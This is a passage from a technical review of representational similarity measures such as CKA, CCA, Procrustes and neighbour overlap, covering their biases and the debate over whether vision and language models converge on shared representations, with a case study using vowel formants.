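|---|---|---|---|
| One direction of variance 1, like the other ninety | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One direction of variance 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One direction of variance 100 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
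| All ninety directions of variance 1, but not the one of variance 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

CKA is higher for networks that share one large direction than for networks that share the other ninety. Procrustes and CCA reverse that order.

### Why CKA replaced CCA

Early comparisons of neural networks used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Two variants soon reduced the influence of low-variance directions. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which applies CCA only to the leading principal components, usually enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues introduced PWCCA, which gives more weight to canonical correlations that account for more of the original activations.

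Kornblith and colleagues rejected CCA's invariance to every invertible linear map on theoretical grounds, partly because CCA fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. They also tested similarity measures by training ten copies of a convolutional image classifier from different random weights and, for each layer of one copy, finding the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth.

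Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time. The two CCA summaries scored 1.4% and 10.6%, PWCCA 11.1%, and the better version of SVCCA 15.1%, while guessing would score roughly 10%. The example with one shared direction suggests that CCA does poorly because its average includes many small directions that do not match, along with the few large principal components that do. In the classifier's final pooling layer, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, one for each image class.

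CKA also showed that a network can have more layers than it needs. In a network eight times as deep as the original, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

The evidence against CCA was weaker for transformers, where all the measures passed the layer test and the mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues still preferred CKA, partly because features in the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer differ in scale, a difference that CCA ignores.

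### Testing measures against changes in function

The layer test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar. To rely less on intuition, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

One test compared BERT models trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the first model closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes fell in between, distinguishing layers once they were four or five apart.

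The measures ranked in a different order on the next test. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what remained to classify sentence sentiment. Before any deletion, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. For each measure, they found how many components had to be deleted before the representation was farther from the original than two models trained with different seeds were from each other.

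| Measure | Components deleted at that point | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain CKA's poor result. When a representation is compared with a copy that keeps only some of its components, CKA is the square root of the share of Σλ² that the copy keeps, where the λ are the representation's eigenvalues. The Procrustes similarity is the square root of the share of Σλ that the copy keeps. If BERT's 768 eigenvalues were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, deleting the smallest 97% of the components would lower CKA only to 0.99 but the Procrustes similarity to 0.72.

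Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into benchmarks and added others. In each, they took the most accurate representation or model as the reference and checked whether those farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the language benchmarks. The last three use unusual test sentences, on which accuracy can differ widely even between models that are similarly accurate on ordinary sentences.

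| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

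Procrustes was the most consistent measure, though its lead was small. It averaged 0.58 over the language benchmarks, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. No measure was very useful on the last two benchmarks.

The fine-tuned models in the third row differed only in their random seed, yet their accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, the measure most sensitive to seeds, tracked these differences best, so some of what looked like noise in the first test may have reflected real differences between models.

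### Moving CKA without changing accuracy

CKA can also fall sharply when function barely changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when some of the points move together. Suppose a share ρ of the activation vectors, at most half, stays in place, while the rest all move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered cloud approaches

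ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/(mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR,

where m is the mean of the vectors that stayed, and PR is the participation ratio of the original cloud. With a large enough shift, nearly all the variance of the altered cloud lies along the line between the two groups. CKA then depends only on how much of the original cloud's variation followed the same split. The next layer can ignore the shift completely if its weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

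Moving a single vector far enough can bring the CKA between the original and altered representations close to 0. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, CKA approaches √50/9,999 ≈ 0.0007 as one vector of typical length is moved farther away. But if the vector moves in a direction in which the others hardly vary, CKA drops to 0.7 only when the vector is about 38 times as far out as a typical one, or about 12 times with 1,000 inputs.

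Procrustes similarity also falls in this situation, but more slowly, and its limit for the single outlier is 0.01. CCA is almost unaffected, because a shift in one direction leaves the activations unchanged in every perpendicular direction. In a layer of p units, at least p − 1 canonical correlations therefore stay at exactly 1.

Davari and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 20,000 random points in two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube away from the other left the distances within each cube unchanged, but CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. They then used the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separable. A single linear classifier had over 90% accuracy on both versions, yet the CKA between them fell to about 0.

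In one experiment, researchers continued training a classifier to keep its original outputs while its table of CKA scores between layers approached a chosen target. Test accuracy was 85.9% for the original network, 85.5% after they raised the CKA between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also produced tables of scores in the shapes of a carrot and a sword. A plot of the network with raised CKA showed that training had moved part of one class away from the other points, although the training objective did not specify this shift.

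In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues reported that very wide or deep networks contain large blocks of layers with high CKA between them. A year later, they traced these blocks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues removed the blocks by training wide networks further, which changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The blocks are real features of the activations but poor evidence that a wide network computes its answers differently from a narrow one.

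The experiments by Davari and colleagues establish that a CKA score alone is not enough to tell whether two networks behave alike. But deliberate training can produce patterns that ordinary training rarely does, and test accuracy does not fully describe a network's function. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on all work that uses CKA, though they recommend particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

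### Too few inputs

Unrelated representations can have a high CKA if the sample is small. The diagonal entries of K and L are the squared lengths of the activation vectors, which are positive in both networks. Their products therefore add up, while the products of the off-diagonal entries mostly cancel. If two unrelated representations both have participation ratio D and vectors of similar length, their CKA on n inputs is about D/(D + n).

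| Participation ratio of both | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Wide layers are more prone to inflated CKA estimates because they can have a higher participation ratio, but extra units cause little inflation if the variance stays in the same few directions. With n inputs, a participation ratio of D and a true CKA of s, the estimate is about (D + sn)/(D + n). For the networks with one shared direction, 100 inputs would give an estimate of 0.69 when the true CKA is 0.53.

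Other measures have the same problem. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated clouds with equal variance in 50 directions have a normalised Procrustes similarity of about 0.19, compared with a CKA of 0.05. Their mean squared canonical correlation is also about 0.05, but it reaches 1 once the number of directions equals the number of inputs.

Debiasing CKA means leaving out the products that pair an input with itself. A widely used estimator from Song and colleagues (2012) sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and adjusts the centring so that every remaining product uses distinct inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. For unrelated representations, the result is close to 0 and can be slightly negative. Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratio also leaves out self-pairs to reduce bias.

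Debiasing does not remove random error or protect against outliers. Some versions of CKA also need more inputs than others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while an RBF kernel of width 0.2 needed 30,000. If that width is a fraction of the median distance, as in Kornblith and colleagues' work, a typical pair of inputs has a kernel value of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, compared with 1 for an input paired with itself. The score then depends on the few pairs that are unusually close.

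CKA computed from brain recordings has a second bias because the recordings contain only a sample of the neurons. Pairing a neuron with itself inflates both parts of the denominator but not the numerator, which compares neurons from different systems. This lowers CKA, whereas using too few inputs raises it. Recording every unit in a network layer avoids the second bias.

### A distance with an unbiased estimator

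Like the corrected participation ratio, debiased CKA keeps a small bias because it is a ratio. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. The general obstacle is that the average value of any estimator based on n independent inputs is a polynomial in the inputs' probabilities, but CKA contains a ratio and a square root.

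The Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients as CKA without dividing them. If ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries in the two centred matrices, then

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩.

Each term is an average of products, so leaving out repeated inputs and repeated units gives an estimate that is correct on average. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q for n inputs and p and q units sampled from the two systems. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so complex inputs such as natural photographs do not require exponentially larger samples.

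The formula also shows how to divide effort between inputs and neurons. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.02, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having only 100 neurons per system. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons when adding either takes about the same effort. They confirmed the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques.

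However, CKD depends on scale. For the networks with one shared direction, CKD² is 190 + 190 − 200 = 180, before dividing the inner products by the number of units as Xiong and colleagues do. Between one of these networks and a copy of itself with activations twice as large, CKD² is 1,710. By this measure, the copy is much farther away than a network that shares only one direction in 91. In the residual stream, where vectors get longer with depth, CKD between layers could mostly reflect vector length.

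In Kornblith and colleagues' layer test, the numerator of CKA alone identified the correct layer only 22.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the full ratio, which gives some idea of how much normalisation can matter. The test did not include CKD, whose two extra terms could make it behave differently. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to scale may be undesirable and do not claim that CKD is better than other measures.

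CKD is also useful for comparing many networks because it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third network is never shorter than the direct distance. Using 1 − CKA as a distance can break this rule. For example, three one-unit networks could have correlations of 0.87 between the first and second, 0.87 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation, so the distances are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the detour through the second network totals only 0.5. The angle whose cosine is CKA does obey the triangle inequality, as does the unsquared Procrustes distance.

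### Separating families of models

A benchmark for similarity measures needs an independent standard of similarity, and *ReSi* (2024) uses two. For the first, it compares differences between representations with differences between the models' predictions. For the second, it builds groups of models that should be similar within each group and dissimilar across groups, then checks whether a measure distinguishes the groups.

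Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, sorted 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet-1k, into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average across families, divided by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of scores.

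| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual units and can split one unit among several partners. Linear prediction fits the activations of one network with weighted sums of the other's units. Among measures that fit one network to another, separation fell as the allowed fit became more flexible, from matching units to rotation to any linear map.

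The ranking was similar for brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the task was to tell visual areas apart across four people. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of that comparison because the large number of voxels relative to the 1,000 images inflated both measures' scores.

A measure with a low d′ is not necessarily bad. If architectures differ in their geometry but contain much the same linearly decodable information, a measure of that information should give similar scores within and across families. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility, and also suggest that the methods themselves may be limited. The d′ test is most relevant to researchers who want to identify a model's family. Ding and colleagues' tests are a better guide for studying differences in ability, and Procrustes did slightly better than CKA on them.

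Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. For each measure, the method builds a network that links every model to its five nearest neighbours. It then repeatedly updates each measure's network using the average of the others, which strengthens links found by several measures. The fused scores had a d′ of 12.42, about three times the best result from a single measure. Simply averaging the measures did not bring a comparable gain.

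Part of this improvement may come from the method rather than from combining measures, because spreading similarity among nearest neighbours tends to tighten clusters even when it adds no new information. A simple average does not control for this, but applying the same procedure to a single measure would. The fused scores also grouped models trained without labels together across architectures, but a fused score cannot show which property those models share. Wu and colleagues say that individual measures are still needed to identify it.

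### One measure or several

The main argument for using several measures is that each can give a misleading score for a different reason. A few large directions or outliers can determine CKA, small directions can determine CCA, and small samples inflate both. Davari and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures, including simple ones such as Procrustes. Xiong and colleagues give the same advice, citing a 2025 publication by Klabunde and colleagues.

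Using several measures also makes it easier for researchers to choose a convenient result, since at least one of seven scores will usually support their conclusion. Averaging the scores hides informative disagreements between them. The scores are not independent either. RSA and linear CKA agree closely in Wu and colleagues' data because they are nearly the same calculation.

The alternative is to choose one measure according to the question. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that the researcher thinks leave two representations equivalent. For example, a rotation-invariant measure is wrong for word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", because a rotation would destroy those meanings. CCA and linear prediction suit questions about which information a linear readout could recover, if there are many more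 inputs than units. CKA and RSA suit questions about the overall pattern of distances, and Procrustes suits questions about how closely one cloud can be laid over another. A question about each input's closest neighbours needs a measure of neighbour overlap.

It is better to start by choosing a measure that fits the research question, because two measures with different invariances can give different scores and both be correct. Researchers should preferably choose before they see the scores. A second measure can then help check which directions produced the result. For the networks with one shared direction, a CKA of 0.53 could mean moderate agreement in every direction or complete agreement in one large direction. A Procrustes similarity of 0.10 rules out moderate agreement in every direction.

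## Whether different models converge on one geometry

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve, even when one learns from images and another from text. The answer has depended on the similarity measure, the number of inputs and the correction for chance.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claimed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's closest neighbours that two networks have in common. Among 78 image models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations. To compare image models with language models, they gave the image models Wikipedia images and the language models the matching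 captions. Language models that predicted text better tended to share more neighbours with the image models.

The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* lays out one argument for expecting convergence. Some training methods lead a model to inner products that match how often two observations occur together, relative to chance. If images and captions both recorded the world without loss, the same events would occur together equally often in both, and models trained on either would learn the same inner products. But captions leave out much of what an image contains, and Huh and colleagues concede that this may limit convergence. Good performance alone may not force networks to agree either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a linear model in which networks can converge perfectly, but most of the lowest-error solutions do not have this property.

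The hypothesis also says that the shared structure reflects reality, which similarity scores cannot establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, so agreement between models could come from a spurious correlation that both have learned. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

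### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose two networks each place five inputs on a line:

| Input | p | q | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 12 |

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of p are q and r in network 1 but q and s in network 2, so p has one match out of two. The points p, q, r, s and t have 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 matches. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the total number of matches divided by the number of neighbours counted in each network, which is 5/10 = 0.5.

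This score equals the score expected by chance. If the second network's k neighbours were chosen at random from the other n − 1 inputs, each of the first network's neighbours would be among them with probability k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 here. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this formula for independent representations. The chance level does not depend on the width of either layer, whereas the CKA of unrelated representations rises with their participation ratio.

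Overlap ignores the order of the k nearest neighbours and all inputs beyond them. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, instead take every triplet of inputs and check whether the same one of two inputs is closer to the third in both networks. The share of comparisons that match has a chance level of 1/2, whatever the sample size or dimension, as long as ties are rare. For the five inputs, 19 of 30 comparisons match.

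The last column of the next table gives the average score after randomly reassigning network 2's positions to the inputs.

| Measure | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Overlap, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap, k = 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Triplet agreement | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The raw overlap more than doubles between k = 1 and k = 3, but the amount by which it exceeds chance falls from 0.15 to 0.12. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 image–caption pairs, so their chance level was 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

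### Neighbourhoods and the global layout

Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still differ in their overall layout. Suppose one network places nine inputs on a line in three groups, at (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (20, 21, 22), and a second network swaps the positions of the last two groups. With k = 2, each input's neighbours are the other two members of its group in both networks, so the neighbourhood overlap is 1, while linear CKA is 0.25.

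Overlap can also rise while CKA stays almost constant. Suppose 1,024 inputs form 32 equal groups, with nearly all the variance between groups. If two networks arrange the groups identically but arrange the members of each group independently, the overlap at k = 10 is 10/31 ≈ 0.32. If training then makes the arrangement inside each group identical, the overlap rises to 1. CKA hardly changes, because it weights directions by the square of their variance, and the directions within groups have very little variance.

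Gröger and colleagues point out that matching the full geometry preserves neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. This is true for an exact match, but when agreement is partial, neither CKA nor neighbourhood overlap usefully bounds the other. For example, two networks that share only the layout of the 32 groups would have a CKA near 1 and a neighbourhood overlap of 0.32.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

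Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons why larger models can look more alike even when they aren't. Wider layers can raise the chance level of CKA and similar measures. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest score across all pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and the largest of 144 independent normal scores is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200 pairs, which raises that average to about 3.6 standard deviations. The real effect is smaller because scores for neighbouring layers are correlated.

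Their correction shuffles which caption belongs to which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recomputes the highest score. After several hundred shuffles, they take the score c that only about 5% of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − c)/(1 − c),

where s is the observed score, or 0 if s is below c.

For CKA, the rescaling roughly corrects the small-sample inflation. With n inputs and participation ratio D, a true CKA of s₀ is measured as (D + s₀n)/(D + n). Shuffled data average about D/(D + n), and setting the threshold c to that average recovers s₀. For example, with D = 500 and 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of 0.2 is measured as 0.46 and shuffled data average 0.33, so the calibrated value is 0.13/0.67 ≈ 0.2. The actual threshold is stricter because it is near the top of the shuffled scores.

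Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models on the original 1,024 image–caption pairs. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability. They computed the Procrustes figures on a smaller set of pairs.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
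| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Calibration barely affects the result for overlap, the measure that Huh and colleagues relied on. For the global measures, calibration mostly removes the increase in similarity with ability. Even so, "no convergence" is somewhat too strong, because correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero and all 204 pairs had a global similarity significantly above chance.

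Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a narrow RBF kernel (width 0.1) was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models. This test has little power. Two points at distance 1 have a kernel value of exp(−50), so both kernel matrices are close to the identity for almost any data. This made the raw scores close to 1 and left little signal for calibration to detect.

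### Fifteen million candidates

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are local. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
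| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Two models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million, so the drop in overlap is not an automatic result of adding candidates. This control included DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which have different training objectives.

Agreement on broad categories can explain the original score. If two models agree only on which group of g inputs each input belongs to, the overlap is k/(g − 1) as long as k is smaller than the group. An overlap of 0.135 at k = 10 requires groups of about 75 inputs, or roughly 14 categories among 1,024 inputs. If k grows in proportion to the collection, the same 14 categories give an overlap of about 0.14 at any collection size, which matches the stable result.

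With 15 million candidates, however, 14 categories would give an overlap of 0.00001. The measured overlap of 0.008 corresponds to about 12,000 categories of 1,250 candidates each. On this simple model, image and text representations share much more than a coarse layout. But Koepke and colleagues report that most matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter missed, and these could account for much of the 0.008. A stricter filter would show how much fine agreement remains.

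In a collection of one million, better language models also no longer had a clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, though the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured ability by science, mathematics, knowledge and logic tests, a line fitted to the older models predicted the recent models' overlap worse than the recent models' average overlap did. With two older measures of language ability, the trend partly continued. The vision model was fixed in each of these comparisons, so they do not show what happens when both models improve together.

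This limits the calibrated result too. The language models in Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so the trend that remains after calibration describes a rise in overlap among an older generation of models. It is weak evidence that the rise will continue.

Short captions could explain part of the gap between modalities, since a text model cannot group cars by pose if the captions never mention it. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Longer descriptions improved agreement between image and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With the long descriptions, CKA between image and language models reached 83–92% of its level between two vision models. RSA, which here compared the rank order of all pairwise distances, reached only 51–58%.

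Koepke and colleagues interpret these results as shared coarse structure with different fine structure, but one of their figures fits this poorly. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA reached 77–85% of the vision level, higher than for all the images together. For the distances between class averages, the score was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision models. Relative to what vision models share, the ordering inside a class is therefore about as well preserved as the layout of the classes.

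### Rankings or distances

Overlap is local and uses only the order of distances, while CKA is global and uses their values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences.

For a global measure that uses only the order of the distances, they take each representation's minimum spanning tree, the n − 1 links that connect all n inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and keeps each link that joins two unconnected parts. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the five-input example, network 1 has the links pq, qr, rs and st, and network 2 has pq, qs, rs and rt. The trees share pq and rs, so the score is 0.5, compared with a chance level of 2/n, or 0.4.

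You et al. compared 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. After calibration, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 model pairs. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

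The spanning tree is less global than this suggests. If no distances are tied, it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up more than half of its links. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore partly a result of how the tree is constructed. You et al. acknowledge that single links need not be long, but they count all links equally. Scoring only the links that join large separate parts would better test global agreement.

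To add distances, they weight each shared link by

exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile. A smaller τ is stricter. With lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
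| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The increase with model size also flattened as τ became smaller, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models, and again when they replaced Euclidean distance with a distance that adapts to the local shape of the point cloud. They infer that models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

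The retained scores give a rough estimate of how much the distances differ. If |ln(a/b)| followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.17, the weighting would retain 85%, 37% and 5.6% of the neighbour score at the three settings, close to the measured values. The distances between shared neighbours would then typically differ by 10–20%. This is not obviously poor agreement, and the measured share falls to 5.8% mostly because τ = 0.01 is so strict.

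It is also unclear whether this agreement is good, because even unrelated models would agree this closely in a point cloud where all distances are within 10% of one another. Shuffling images and captions does not isolate this effect, because it destroys the shared neighbours along with the agreement in distance. A better control would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle the distances among them.

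The flattening of the trend may also be partly noise. An overlap of 0.135 at k = 10 means about 1,380 shared neighbours in total across 1,024 inputs. At τ = 0.01, their weights add up to about 80. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, the total is below one by the exponential estimate, which leaves almost nothing for detecting a trend.

Soares and colleagues prove that perfect triplet agreement is equivalent to an overlap of 1 at every k up to n − 2. They also cite a theorem that, under suitable conditions, the order of the distances determines the whole geometry as the number of points grows, apart from rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. Models with identical rankings on very many inputs would therefore have nearly the same metric geometry. Current models can agree on order without agreeing on distance only because they agree on a small part of the ranking.

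### Observations that would separate the claims

The competing claims predict different results on large, deduplicated collections with recent models:

| Claim | Present evidence | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbourhoods | Overlap rises with ability in older models, after calibration, among 1,024 inputs | Overlap at fixed small k rises with ability among millions of inputs |
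| Shared distance rankings | RSA across modalities is 51–58% of the level between vision models | Triplet agreement rises with ability for distant inputs as well as close ones |
| Shared metric geometry | The trend in CKA mostly disappears after calibration | Distances between shared neighbours agree better than after shuffling them, and the difference grows with ability |
| Shared topology | Spanning-tree overlap rises with model size in older models | Models agree increasingly on the links between large groups, and on loops or holes in the cloud |

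Gröger and colleagues call agreement on neighbours "topological", and You and colleagues derive their tree from a topological method that tracks how separate parts of a cloud merge. Neither measure can detect a loop. A line of months has 11 of the 12 neighbouring pairs in a ring of months, missing only December and January, and the two shapes can have the same spanning tree.

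## The inputs, the grouping and the layer: choices made before the statistic

The value of a similarity measure depends on which inputs supply the rows of the activation matrix. In the earlier example of five inputs on a line, linear CKA between the two networks was 0.66. Without input r it rises to 0.95, and without input t it falls to 0.30. Both of these comparisons use four inputs and the same measure, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.30 comes entirely from which input is missing.

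A comparison's condition set is the set of inputs or categories it measures distances between. Researchers choose which inputs to include and, if each row of the matrix averages several inputs, how to group them. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue that these choices can change a conclusion more than the choice of measure does, and that papers rarely report them. A measure's invariances don't protect against the effects of these choices, because they apply only after the matrix has been built.

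### Vowels as an external reference

We usually don't know how a network should arrange its inputs, so when two analyses disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski chose vowels because phonetics provides an arrangement that is independent of the networks. The vocal tract has resonances called formants. The two lowest depend on how high and how far forward the tongue is, and software can measure them from a recording. Each vowel category therefore has a position in a plane, and we can calculate the distance between any two categories.

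They used recordings in fifteen languages, with between 5 (Spanish) and 28 (English) vowel categories. For each of 27 representations, they averaged the vectors within each spoken vowel, then averaged the results across all vowels of the same category. They then computed the rank correlation between the cosine distances separating the categories and the corresponding formant distances, a form of RSA. The table gives the median score across languages.

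| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| Formant reference compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| Eight trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| Spectral features, computed without learning | 0.854 |
| Four neural audio codecs | 0.842 |
| Raw frequencies of the first four formants | 0.757 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.502 |
| An image model applied to pictures of the sound | 0.330 |

The scale runs from the untrained networks' score to a perfect score. The gap of 0.047 between trained models and spectral features is 9.4% of that range, and other effects can be judged against it. The reference describes one measurable property of speech, so a model that arranges vowels differently is not necessarily worse.

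### Which vowels, and how many

Khaous and Wisniewski drew random subsets of the 28 English categories and recomputed the gap between HuBERT Large, a trained speech model, and a standard set of spectral features. The last column below gives an estimate of how often the spectral features would do better than HuBERT Large, assuming the gaps are normally distributed.

| Categories compared | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets | Order reversed |
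|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | under 1% |
| 28 | 0.059 | – | – |

Two analysts who each pick five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, although the average gap is only 0.0545. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of categories matters and the number does not, but this is true of the number only for the average gap. The spread across subsets falls sixfold between 5 and 20 categories, so the number strongly affects how far readers can trust any single result. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because two sets of 20 drawn from 28 must share at least 12 members. Five categories also give only ten distances to rank, so a few swaps in their order can change the correlation a lot.

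A random subset may be one that no phonetician would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the subsets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages, the standard deviation at five categories fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which was still twice the average gap. Four statistics describing how well a subset covers the vowel plane explained only a tenth of the variation in the gap. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore recommend that papers list every category.

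Grouping also affects the comparison, because a coarse grouping raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

Khaous and Wisniewski tested how the choice of inputs affects the comparison by varying a common filter that discards very short vowels. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the cut-off from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. The researchers had hoped to predict such effects with a simple check of whether the filter removed some categories more than others. Across the fifteen languages, the check's result correlated at only 0.12 with the filter's effect on the comparison.

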